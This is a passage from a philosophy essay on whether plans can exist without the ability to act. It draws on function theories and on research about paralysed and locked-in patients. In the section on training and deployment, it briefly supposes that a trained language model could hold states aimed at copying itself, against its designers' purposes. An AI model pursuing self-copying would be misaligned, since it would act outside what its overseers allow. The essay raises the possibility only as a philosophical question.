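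Without restrictions, this reply would cover everything. Milligan points out that he would count as disposed to create universes, since he might do so if he turned into a god with suitable powers. He therefore adopts Strawson's rule that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include its becoming an agent. So a pile of the chemicals in Milligan's body isn't disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, as he is, even though it would applaud if someone first assembled it into him.

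Strawson needs this rule for the Weather Watchers. If we could test their dispositions by imagining them with legs, they would probably walk, so they would count as disposed to behave, and his story would not threaten the dispositional account of desire. But the rule also prevents anyone from arguing that a Weather Watcher has a plan because it has a blocked disposition to move. A Weather Watcher has no working system to block, and to have one it would first have to become an agent, in the sense of something capable of outward behaviour.

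The paralysed pianist is already an agent. Milligan says that paralysed people keep their dispositions, and that they are frustrated partly because these dispositions don't lead to actions. He defines being disposed to act in terms of what someone would *try* to do. By that definition, the pianist at breakfast is disposed to play, because he will try when the time comes and his beliefs and aims don't have to change first.

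The pianist at supper won't try, because he has accepted the diagnosis. He might go to the keyboard if he learned that his hands were working again, but Milligan's second rule may exclude this. Under that rule, the triggering conditions can't include a change in someone's beliefs about what is desirable, or about which acts would bring about a desired outcome. Otherwise Gandhi would have had a disposition to mass murder, since he might have tried to kill people if he had come to think it desirable. Someone who would act only after such a change has a disposition to *acquire* a disposition. Milligan cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) for the opposite view, that this distinction is a quibble.

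Even if the distinction is sound, it may not count against the pianist. Milligan lets his applause depend on his coming to believe that the opera is over, because this is a belief about his circumstances. "My hands work again" looks like a belief of the same kind. The pianist has never forgotten which movements produce the opening chord or doubted that playing it would be good. So if he would go straight to the keyboard on hearing the news, we can reasonably say that he had a plan all along.

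So the appeal to a blocked disposition can work when the bearer has lost an ability, most clearly when the bearer doesn't know about the loss, but not when the bearer has been totally incapable from the start.

### Trying without moving

Milligan's answer depends on the pianist being able to try. Brian O'Shaughnessy, Jennifer Hornsby and Hugh McCann all hold, in different ways, that trying to move is something a person does before any muscle contracts. If so, paralysis can prevent the movement without preventing the trying.

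O'Shaughnessy's argument starts with an ordinary action, such as an uninjured pianist raising her hand. Suppose a visitor watching her has heard a false rumour that the hand is paralysed. He may say that she is trying to raise it, and he would be right. But his doubts make no difference to her, so she would have been trying even if he hadn't been there. We don't usually mention the trying because nobody expects her to fail. Hornsby also uses this argument, and concludes that every action is an event of trying, which normally causes the muscles to contract.

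In 1890 William James reported a case that supports the idea that trying can occur without the movement. A patient had lost all feeling in his arm. His doctor asked him to close his eyes and raise it, and then held it down. When the patient opened his eyes, he was surprised that the arm hadn't moved. He had evidently done something that he took to be raising his arm. He wasn't paralysed, and only experiments can show how far paralysed people are like him. But the pianist at breakfast could be in much the same position. If he turns his attention to the opening chord and tries to play it, his plan has led to an act, though not the one he planned.

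This weakens the argument against his plan. The argument was that a state can't be a plan if its bearer could never act on it, and someone who tries to play because he has decided to play is acting on his decision. He can't carry out the plan, but neither can the lost walker. An attempt at supper would also be acting on his decision, if Ludwig is right that someone with nerve damage can try to move an arm while expecting to fail. However, that attempt would be poor evidence of a plan, because he might be making it to satisfy a neurologist, and Holguín and Lederman's examples show that people can try hard to do things they don't intend to do.

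Perhaps the creature can also try to get into the shade, by willing itself there. James would have had some sympathy with this idea, since he wrote that he could will a distant table to slide across the floor towards him. The table wouldn't move, but he thought the willing was as genuine as when he willed to write.

But James had spent his life moving his own arms, and could borrow the feeling of effort from there.

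When the paralysed pianist tries to move a finger, the attempt is an attempt to move *that finger* partly because the same kind of event used to move it. The creature has no such history connecting an inner effort with moving left, moving right or moving at all. Adams demands an account of what makes an attempt an attempt at one thing and not another, which is hard to give for the creature. Ludwig's view of the severed arm suggests the same conclusion. If trying is an inner act, then someone who has lost an ability can still try to use it, as long as enough of the old machinery remains, but the creature probably can't try to move.

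### Plans for acts of thought

The creature cannot act outwardly at all, but it may still be able to carry out plans about its own thinking, such as thinking about the rock first and the cold later.

How much it could do in this way depends on how much of thinking is action, and Strawson later gave a strict answer. According to Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Strawson counted only two kinds of mental event as actions, volition and "catalysis", which is Seli's term for preparing the mind to receive thoughts. Decisions, judgements and creative ideas aren't actions on this view, because people don't intentionally control the results of their thinking.

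Suppose the creature wants to know what 17 times 19 is. It can't decide to think "323", because it would already have to know the answer. On Strawson's strict view, it can only turn its mind to the problem and wait for the answer. But it could still be settled on turning to the problem now and to the weather later, and then do so. On a more generous view of mental action, it could also plan the steps of the multiplication.

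Moving into the shade is still not an act of thought. But suppose the creature mistakenly believes that it can move, and decides to work out when the shade will reach the rock and set off then. It stops thinking about the cold to do the calculation. The calculation is a step in the plan, and the creature does it because of the plan. So it has acted on a plan it could never carry out, much as the lost walker does with each step.

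This is the strongest case for saying that the creature has a plan, but it depends on several assumptions. The creature must be able to decide on mental acts and carry them out, and it must do the calculation in order to move, not just while daydreaming about moving. It must also have some idea of what moving would be, even though it knows no way to do it. A Weather Watcher that knew it could never move would have no reason to do the calculation other than an interest in the weather.

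## Asking what the state is for

A fire extinguisher is for putting out fires even if it has always been empty. Similarly, a state may be a plan because its function is to guide action, even if it could never do so. Dispositional accounts instead classify a state by what it would make its bearer do. On the functional view, the paralysed pianist could have a plan to play. Whether the creature without muscles could have a plan to move depends on where functions come from.

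### The shopping list

In Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but the men should respond differently if a list doesn't match what is in the basket. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, he should change his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If the shopper's list says "butter" and he has picked up margarine, changing the list would not correct his mistake, which was in what he bought.

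Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to fit the world, whereas a plan, like the shopper's list, is something the world is supposed to come to fit. A *directive state*, like an order, has the function of making the world match its content.

A shopping list is still a shopping list if the shop has no butter or the shopper breaks his leg. Anscombe also considers facts that can make an order "fall to the ground". If a sergeant orders a soldier to march and the soldier can't stand up, the sergeant has still given an order. Anscombe found this comparison inadequate for her own problem, which was how people know what they are doing without observing it. But it suggests that a state can still be directive when its bearer is unable to carry it out.

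Direction of fit doesn't separate plans from wishes, though. If someone wishes the rain would stop and it continues, the wish isn't a mistake she ought to correct. A plan must have the more specific job of getting its bearer to do something.

It is also unclear what makes the world "supposed to" fit a state. An order and a forecast for Saturday can both fail to match what happens, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which one should fit the other. We know which of the two lists to correct because we know what the shopper and the detective are doing. Nobody uses the creature's state as a list, so its direction of fit must have some other source.

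### Functions that come from history

The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives an account of where functions come from in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why things of its kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. A baby's heart may be so malformed at birth that it could never pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we call it malformed.

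*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes this kind of theory as a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. One attraction is that it explains how a part can malfunction. It also allows a thing to have a function that it rarely performs. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, though very few ever do.

The theory has to exclude some effects that help explain why a thing persists. Butlin mentions Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Millikan can exclude this case because the leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks that poisoned people.

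Millikan derives the function of a new thing, such as a decision to play a Schubert sonata tonight, from the function of what produces it. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching its background, so if the animal sits on a tartan rug, its new pattern has the function of matching that rug. Similarly, the human capacity to make plans presumably spread because plans led people to do useful things, so each new plan has the function of bringing about the planned action. The paralysed pianist's decision to play therefore has the function of getting him to play, even though his nerves can no longer carry the signal.

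The pianist's decisions used to move his hands, whereas the malformed heart never pumped. A closer parallel to the heart is a woman, paralysed from birth, who decides to walk to the window. Her decisions have never moved her legs, though her ancestors' decisions moved theirs. That ancestral history may also help with Adams's question of what makes an attempt an attempt at one thing and not another, because it connects an inner effort with walking even though nothing in her own past does.

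The creature has no such ancestors, so none of its states has the function of producing movement. It's hard to see how natural selection could have favoured any of its ways of thinking, since none of them affected what it did. If ancestors that stuck to one question at a time used less energy, that would give its settled states the function of saving energy, not of getting it into the shade. The creature might still learn that concentrating on one question produces answers sooner. If learning can give states functions too, some of its states could have the function of directing its thoughts.

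The answer is less clear if the creature's distant ancestors walked before they took root, because its decisions might then have inherited a function from theirs. But some cave fish have useless eyes that descend from working ones, and it sounds wrong to say that those eyes are still for seeing. Some philosophers therefore count only fairly recent selection when deciding what a trait is for. On that view, there is no sharp point at which the creature's decisions would have stopped being for walking.

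We can't tell from history whether the pianist at supper still has a plan or only a wish. If he is still settled on playing, his state has the function of making him play.

### Functions that come from present contribution

In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a theory of function that does not depend on ancestry. On his view, a part's function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of the larger system we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain circulation, but to thump if we want to explain how doctors diagnose heart disease with a stethoscope.

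On this theory, the malformed heart doesn't have the function of pumping, because it contributes nothing to circulation. It therefore doesn't malfunction. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, makes the similar criticism that if a function is only a causal role, a part that stops doing its usual work has simply taken on a different role. ("Etiological" functions come from a thing's causal history.)

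The tied pianist still has the capacity to play, and her decision is part of how she exercises it. The paralysed pianist has lost that capacity, so his decision can't contribute to it. It does contribute to other things, such as his call to the piano tuner. So his state functions to get the piano tuned but not to get him to play it, which is odd, because he is having it tuned only in order to play. The creature's state may likewise contribute to its calculation about the shade, but not to any movement.

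The two theories also disagree about when a new function begins. Suppose engineers fit the creature with a device that detects its decisions to move and pushes it into the shade. For Cummins, the decisions have the function of moving the creature as soon as the device works, provided we count the creature and the device as one system. On a historical theory, they acquire that function only after selection or learning has favoured them for this effect, for example if the creature learns that deciding to move cools it down. If the engineers instead connected the paralysed pianist to mechanical hands, Cummins would hold that his decisions had regained their function, while Millikan would hold that they had never lost it.

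Millikan's theory fits the argument from ordinary failure better, because on her theory the paralysed pianist's decision has a function that it can fail to perform. Cummins's theory is more useful for predicting what a bearer will do tonight.

### The rest of the kind

David Lewis's essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) suggests a third approach. Lewis imagines a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to get rid of it. Lewis also imagines a Martian whose pain has the same causes and effects as ours, although his body contains nothing like our nerves. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain.

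Lewis's solution was to make causal roles relative to a population, as Closer to Truth's *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal Role Identity Theory* explains. The madman is in pain because his state plays the role of pain in humans generally, even though it doesn't in him. The Martian is in pain because his state plays that role in Martians.

Lewis gave four criteria for choosing the population. Perhaps it should be us, since the word "pain" is ours. The population should include the individual, who should preferably not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. The table applies these criteria to Lewis's two cases and to two bearers of plan-like states.

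| Criterion | Madman among humans | Martian among Martians | Paralysed pianist among humans | Creature among its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The population is us | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The individual belongs to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The individual isn't exceptional in it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| It is a natural kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paralysed pianist is like the madman. In other people, a state like his leads to playing, so it can count as a plan in him too. The creature is like the Martian, so we should look at what its states do in its own kind. But no state has ever produced movement in any member of that kind. If producing action is part of a plan's role, no state plays that role in these creatures, and none of them has a plan.

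Even if the creature's brain could contain exactly the state that makes humans walk, choosing humans as its population would meet only two of the four criteria, because the creature isn't human. A better objection is that a plan's role lies entirely in thinking, in which case the creature's kind might have plans. Lewis's method can't settle whether the role lies entirely in thinking, because we have to specify the role before looking for the state that plays it.

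The method also makes a person's mental states depend on other people in a strange way. Imagine that an epidemic paralyses everyone else on Earth. Nothing changes in the pianist's brain, but states like his no longer lead to playing in anyone. If only living people count, his plan has disappeared. Including people who lived earlier avoids this result, but it brings Lewis's view closer to Millikan's.

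*Of Mice and Madmen* raises a broader difficulty, though not as a reason to reject Lewis's kind of functionalism. If we identify an individual's states mainly by what is typical in its population, we can interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires, because individual states could change places without affecting what is typical. So facts about people in general can't show that the pianist has decided to play rather than go swimming. For that, we need facts about him, such as his call to the tuner.

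### A bearer with no history

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson denied that it has any thoughts. He argued that it can't recognise his friends because it has never met them.

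If the lightning instead copies a healthy pianist just after she has decided to play a Schubert sonata, the copy sits down and plays it. The copy's decision has no ancestors and wasn't shaped by learning, so it has no function on a historical theory. If plans need functions of this sort, the copy played the whole sonata without having a plan to play it. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about agency. He thinks being an agent requires a history of learning, so Swampman would not be an agent immediately. On Cummins's theory, the copy's decision does have the function of producing the performance, because it contributes to the performance.

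A lightning strike could also create a copy of the paralysed pianist at breakfast. The copy can't play, so on Cummins's view its decision has no such function, and the copy has no history that could give the decision one. Yet the copy is physically identical to the man in the next bed, who on Millikan's view does have a plan. If the copy also telephones the tuner and refuses a dinner invitation, it is hard to believe that only one of them has a plan.

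Someone who thinks a state's history matters can reply that if the wind traces the word "butter" in the sand, it has not written a shopping list, even if someone could shop from it. This is persuasive for marks, which need a user, but less so for a state that is already guiding its bearer's other decisions. Lewis's method may give no answer about the copy made by lightning, because it isn't clear that the copy belongs to the human species. Closer to Truth describes his view as indeterminate for unique beings.

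### Ward's test

A state can affect what a system does without representing anything. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) gives the example of a motor neuron in the spinal cord. When it fires, a muscle contracts, but the neuron doesn't represent the command "contract". Ward calls such a state a *trigger*, and says the heart's contractions are triggers too.

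She contrasts these with a state in the premotor cortex, a part of the brain involved in preparing movements, that makes a monkey grasp an object. The state can lead to different finger movements, depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. For Ward, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It makes a *specific* contribution to an outcome, which means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome.
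2. It *could* bring about that outcome through different behaviours.

The first condition excludes states that help with almost every action. For example, some states of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they don't represent throwing. Under the second condition, a state may represent grasping even if it has only ever produced one movement, as long as it would produce a different one if the animal lost a finger or something blocked its arm.

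The tied pianist's decision passes this test. She could work at the knots or shout for help, and then play on whichever piano was available. Choosing a different piece, such as one by Brahms, would change what the audience heard.

Whether the paralysed pianist's decision meets the two conditions depends on what we hold fixed when we ask what he could do. If his nerves worked, he would play in many different ways, such as with new fingerings or on a higher stool. If we hold his injury fixed, no behaviour leads to his playing, so his decision fails the second condition. It also fails the first, because changing from Schubert to Brahms would make no difference to a performance that never happens. Ward's examples favour this stricter reading, since the animal with a missing finger still grasps.

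Her reason for the test counts against the pianist too. She thinks we should attribute directive content when it helps explain how a system achieves an outcome despite changing conditions, and the pianist never manages to play. His decision could still represent getting to the concert hall, which he can do by taxi or with a nurse's help. It would be hard to explain why he takes so much trouble to get there unless we mention playing.

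The creature has no outward behaviours, so its state can't represent being in the shade. It might represent *knowing when the shade will arrive* if the state could lead to that knowledge either by counting or by comparing today with yesterday. Whether those are two behaviours is debatable. Ward acknowledges that if we divide behaviours finely enough, a heart has many ways of pumping, such as at 80 beats a minute or at 90. She suggests letting the purpose of an explanation decide what counts as a different behaviour, or asking whether the part of the system that uses the state treats the behaviours differently. She doesn't claim that either suggestion solves the problem, and ways of thinking may be even harder to count.

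Ward also describes how a supporter of historical functions could adapt her test by requiring the state to have the *function* of producing the outcome rather than the ability to produce it. The paralysed pianist would then pass, and the creature would still fail. The lightning copy of the healthy pianist, which passes Ward's original test, would fail this one. Passing either test isn't enough to make a state a plan, because Ward also counts a bee's dance and a flashing yellow traffic light as directive representations.

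### Training, design and deployment

An artificial system has no biological ancestors, but Butlin argues that learning from feedback can give its parts functions in a similar way. A neural network contains adjustable numbers called weights. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. A part's function is then to produce the effect for which training preserved it.

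A system can have parts with functions without having goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by comparing its answers with the correct labels. As Butlin points out, its answers never affected which picture came next, so it couldn't learn to give an answer for its effect on what followed. In *reinforcement learning*, a system's outputs change its situation, and it learns from rewards that may arrive many steps later.

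One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, the system adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action there. Suppose a program earns a reward for copying a file but nothing for opening the folder that contains it. The estimated values are 10 for copying and 0 for opening the folder, and γ is 0.9. After the program opens the folder, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for opening folders rises, and it will come to open them because doing so leads to copying.

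Butlin holds that systems that learn in this way have goals, and that they keep them after training ends. He adds that this isn't the same as a person having a goal in mind, so it falls well short of a plan. But it does mean that the file-copying program's states are still for copying files even if engineers move it to a computer with no files, much as the paralysed pianist's decisions are still for playing. A program whose outputs had never affected anything would be more like the creature, because feedback can favour only effects that have occurred.

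Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, since their outputs in training don't affect their later inputs. He notes that developers sometimes add reinforcement learning, and by his criteria, a model that learned over many steps of a task could have goals. If the model never copied itself in training, training can't have favoured any state for producing copies. However, training might have favoured a general capacity to pursue whatever outcome a task requires, and a new state aimed at copying could get its function from that capacity, like the chameleon's tartan pattern. Finding out whether a given model has such a capacity would take experiments.

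A designer's purpose can give a state a function even if no state of that kind has ever performed it. Suppose engineers build Bratman, Israel and Pollack's planning system for a new warehouse robot, and then the company cancels the motors. The store of adopted plans is still for guiding the robot, although no robot of this design has ever moved. So designers can give a machine a function that evolution couldn't have given the creature.

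Nobody designs the individual states of a trained network, though, and engineers often don't know what those states do. The philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that parts of such networks therefore have no functions that come from human intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* disagrees, and compares those parts with the minerals in Roman concrete, which form tiny plates that resist cracking and so make the concrete last in seawater. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last, so forming plates was the minerals' function.

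The abstract calls functions of this kind *deployment functions*. A system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part's deployment function is what the part contributes to that. If a company deploys a language model to answer questions, a state that leads towards copying the model does not have copying as its deployment function. The state would gain that function if a thief used the model to spread copies of itself.

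The abstract is about how internal states represent the world, not about plans. It argues that researchers mostly want to know how a model's parts contribute to the tasks people use it for. Looking for that contribution works well for a state that is supposed to detect errors in a question, but badly for detecting plans that nobody wanted, because a state at odds with everyone's purposes contributes to none of them. Training history is a better guide to such plans, since training can favour effects that neither designers nor users intended.

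In the table, "yes" means that the state has the function of producing the planned act. The bearer must also be settled on the act for the state to be a plan. An artificial system's kind consists of systems with the same design.

| Source of function | Momentary impossibility | Lost ability | Never had the ability, but others of its kind do | Total incapacity throughout its kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
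| Natural selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present contribution | Yes | No | No | No |
| Role in others of its kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the role includes producing action |
| Training | Yes, if training favoured the state for this | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if it is a copy of a system trained for this | No |
| Designers' purposes | Yes, if they intended this | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
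| Deployment | Yes, if people use the system for this | Yes, as a malfunction, if people use the system for this | Doubtful, since the part has never contributed | No |

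## People who cannot move: what the evidence shows

On Millikan's theory, if the paralysed pianist decides to play, his decision still has the function of getting him to play. The theory doesn't settle whether people in his condition keep making such decisions, but neuroscientists have some evidence about this from people with several kinds of paralysis.

### Intended movements after a spinal injury

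An injury high in the spinal cord can paralyse the arms and legs (tetraplegia) without harming the brain. *Neuroprosthetics* describes work in 2006 by Leigh Hochberg and colleagues with a tetraplegic man who had 96 tiny electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. Three years after his injury, cells in this area still changed their firing when he intended to move his hand, and a computer used these changes to move a cursor.

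In 2015, Tyson Aflalo and colleagues recorded from a tetraplegic patient's posterior parietal cortex, an area toward the back of the brain where cells are active when people plan movements. According to *Neuropsychology of the parietal lobe*, a computer decoded the movements he imagined and showed them on a screen. Some cells responded specifically to the left limb or the right.

Neuroscientists use "movement plan" to mean neural activity that represents a movement about to happen, which may last only a second or two. This is different from a longer-term plan, such as deciding on a concert in June. Even over a few seconds, a plan can be hard to tell from an imagined act. *The human primary somatosensory cortex encodes imagined movement* (2020) describes a 34-year-old tetraplegic man who imagined moving his hand to a starting point, waited, and then imagined reaching for a target. Cells in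 an area that normally processes touch responded while he imagined the reach but not while he planned it.

Other participants try to move instead of imagining it. In *Decoding and geometry of ten finger movements in human posterior parietal cortex*, Guan, Aflalo and colleagues (2023) asked two tetraplegic people to attempt to move individual fingers, and later sorted the recorded attempts by finger. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), the participant was a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He attempted to speak, and a computer turned the brain activity recorded by 256 electrodes into text, still with 97.5 per cent accuracy more than eight months after the electrodes were implanted.

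These results support one assumption behind the case for the pianist's plan, namely that much of the machinery for moving can keep working without the movement when the damage is below the brain. The lost ability may even return in some form. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that does this for one person with complete tetraplegia.

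But each study had only one or two participants, who were moving or imagining because a researcher had asked them to. Someone who tries to bend a paralysed finger for an experiment may not intend to bend it, for the reasons Holguín and Lederman give. He may intend only to produce a useful recording.

### Imagining tennis

A patient in a vegetative state is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman in 2006, five months after a severe head injury left her in this state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home, while a functional MRI scanner measured changes in blood flow in her brain. Blood flow increased in different regions for the two tasks, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

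Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for similar responses in 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. Each had a scan or an EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and about a third had both. At the bedside, 241 didn't follow any command or speak intelligibly. Of these, 60 (25 per cent) followed a command according to the scan or the EEG.

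This figure is easy to misquote. *Can she hear me?* (2026) gives "up to 1 in 4" for patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, another name for the vegetative state. But the 241 also included patients who showed some awareness, for example by following an object with their eyes, and these made up 53 per cent of the 60.

Bodien and colleagues think the word "tennis" is unlikely to set off the brain activity by itself, because patients have to keep the task up for minutes. False negatives are common, though. Of the 112 participants who followed commands or spoke at the bedside, only 43 responded on the scan or the EEG. The two methods rarely agreed beyond chance, and the proportion of unresponsive patients with a positive result ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another. So a patient with a negative result may still be able to form intentions.

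A positive result is good evidence that the patient understood an instruction and acted on it. But if the instruction was to imagine tennis, she carried it out in full, because she was not asked to play. The table compares this with two other instructions. Bodien and colleagues list both "imagine opening and closing your hand" and "open and close your hand" among the commands in their study. The last row is an invented example.

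| Instruction | What she would have to do | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine playing tennis | Imagine it | Yes |
| Open and close your hand | Move her hand | No, though she may try |
| Imagine tennis if your answer is yes | Give an answer | Yes, if someone is reading the scan |

The plain command to move is the most relevant to the pianist. If a patient's brain responds to it and her hand stays still, she may have tried to move and failed, like James's patient whose doctor was holding his arm down. Bodien and colleagues counted a patient as positive if she responded to any of the tasks, so we can't tell from the 25 per cent how many patients were trying to move and how many were imagining something. Even a patient who tried may have decided to move only when she heard the command, whereas the conductor's plan had to last from one day to the next and rule out a trip to Vienna.

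### The extinction hypothesis

ALS can eventually take away all voluntary movement, including eye movement. A person who is still aware but can no longer use any muscle to communicate is *completely locked in*. Without special equipment, such a person is as close to total incapacity as a human being gets.

In *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis* (2008), Kübler and Birbaumer combined results from 35 people who had trained to control a computer with their brain activity. Most had ALS. People with more severe paralysis did worse, but this relationship disappeared when Kübler and Birbaumer left out the seven who were completely locked in. None of those seven regained even the ability to answer yes or no. People with nearly complete paralysis could still learn the task, so something seemed to change when people lost their last remaining movement.

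The subtitle of their paper asks whether goal-directed thinking becomes extinct in completely paralysed patients. "Extinction" is a term from research on learning. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing if the food stops coming. A completely paralysed person may decide to raise her hand or ask for a drink a thousand times without anything happening. *Locked Out* (2017) explains the hypothesis that if her decisions no longer lead to behaviour, she will in time lose the ability to form intentions at all. *Ideomotor silence* (2012) is less tentative and claims that intentional thought does die out in long-term complete paralysis. It also discusses rats paralysed with the drug curare.

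Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, trace the background theory to Aristotle and William James. On this theory, people can think of a movement because they have perceived themselves making it, so thoughts come from movements and not the other way round. An action links a stimulus, a response and an effect, and people adjust the response when the effect isn't what they expected. If responses have no effects, these links should weaken.

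If the hypothesis is true, it gives some support to the argument against unexecutable plans, because it implies that intentions people are unable to carry out eventually die out. But it doesn't show that people can't have such intentions. It assumes they can, since an intention can die out during paralysis only if the person still has it when the paralysis begins. The paralysed conductor could still have had a plan on Monday, although she might have lost the capacity for planning if she had stayed completely cut off for long enough.

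The seven failures could also have other explanations. *Locked Out* mentions that completely locked-in patients may slip into deep sleep during the day, sometimes for only tens of seconds, which would ruin a session. *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked in state* (2011) follows one patient with ALS through the loss of all muscle activity. Brain responses suggested that the patient's cognition was intact, but the patient could no longer use a visual interface or learn through sight or touch. An experimenter who relied on the patient's sight or touch could easily have concluded that the patient had stopped wanting anything.

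In 2019, a journal retracted a paper that had seemed to refute the hypothesis, so the paper's results can't count against it. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) had reported that four completely locked-in patients could answer yes-or-no questions. According to Switzerland Global Enterprise, Birbaumer, the senior author, said that the results overturned his own theory.

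### The man who spelled messages

A better test came from a man born in 1985 who was diagnosed with ALS in 2015. He used an eye-tracker to communicate until he could no longer fix his gaze. His family then read his eye movements, and later a computer did. He expected to lose his eye movements too and asked for another method. While he could still answer with his eyes, he consented to brain surgery. His last successful conversation by eye movement was in February 2019, and in March surgeons put two 64-electrode arrays into the motor areas of his brain.

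*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) reports that nothing the researchers tried worked for nearly three months. The patient's brain cells responded when somebody else moved his fingers, but not consistently when the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot.

On day 86 after the operation, the researchers stopped trying to detect movements. They let the patient hear the firing rate of a few cells as a tone between 120 and 480 hertz, which rose when the cells fired faster. He changed the pitch at his first attempt, and by day 98 he could match a target tone. He could then choose letters by making a high tone for "yes" or a low tone for "no" as a synthesised voice read out groups of letters and then single letters.

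He matched the target in 86.6 per cent of 5,700 practice trials. He tried to spell on 107 days, and three of the researchers, rating the output independently, found it intelligible on 44 of them. He averaged about one character a minute, so a request such as "kein shirt aber socken" ("no shirts but socks") would take about 20 minutes.

He asked for his head to be raised when visitors came, told his wife to buy a blender for soups with meat, and invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. On day 295 he suggested changes to the spelling program, including a way to save and edit whole phrases. On day 462 he set out a series of meals: curry with potato, then bolognese, and potato soup later. These look like plans in the ordinary sense, because they have ordered steps and depend on other people to carry them out, as the paralysed pianist's plans would if he directed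 a student.

Such sentences would be very hard to produce by chance, as Putnam argued about his decoded V-waves. Still, the evidence comes from one man, the research group overlaps with the one behind the retracted paper, and the people who rated the messages co-wrote the study. Silvoni and colleagues, again including Birbaumer, analyzed the messages at greater length but collected no new data. A replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

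The man may also not have been completely locked in. Chaudhary and colleagues found small differences between his eye movements for "yes" and "no" when they averaged over tens of trials, but these were too unreliable to use. They acknowledge that more sensitive measurements might have revealed some remaining voluntary control.

Silvoni and colleagues state that a single patient who first learned to use an interface after complete paralysis had begun would disprove the extinction hypothesis. This man comes close, because he already knew the spelling program but had to learn to control the tone. They conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating, partly because he had been completely paralysed for only about four months before he succeeded. The later messages don't extend that period much, because by then his choices were having effects again. His case therefore counts against the idea that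 goals disappear soon after the last movement, but it doesn't show what happens to someone who spends ten years without affecting anything.

A second limit matters more for the pianist. The man still had plans for soup and visitors, but the researchers never found a reliable sign that he could still try to move his hand. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the disease may have damaged the cells, or that the long absence of sensation from his muscles may have changed them. So he may have kept the general ability to plan but lost whatever makes an inner effort an attempt to move *this* finger. If so, he could have decided that there would be music this evening, and perhaps also to play it himself, but he might have had no way to begin an attempt.

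### People who deny that they are paralysed

A stroke in one half of the brain can paralyse the opposite side of the body. Some patients then deny that anything is wrong, a condition called *anosognosia*. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (2025) notes that in severe cases they may claim to have done things they didn't do. For example, a patient asked to clap might raise one hand and report that she had clapped.

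A patient who says she moved her paralysed hand may only be mistaken about what happened, or she may really have intended to move it. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* (Garbarini and Pia, 2013) reviews experiments that help distinguish these possibilities. If you draw straight lines with your right hand while drawing circles with your left, the lines tend to become oval. This seems to come from the commands the brain prepares, not from the movements themselves. So if the healthy hand's lines become oval while the paralysed hand lies still, the brain is probably preparing circles for the paralysed hand.

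Garbarini and colleagues found this effect in patients who denied their paralysis, whose lines became oval, as healthy people's do. The lines did not become oval in patients who knew they were paralysed. So a patient who denies her paralysis seems to intend to draw the circle and to start trying, although her hand can't move. She resembles the pianist at breakfast, before he has heard the diagnosis, except that she would still believe she could move her hand after the doctor had shown her the scans.

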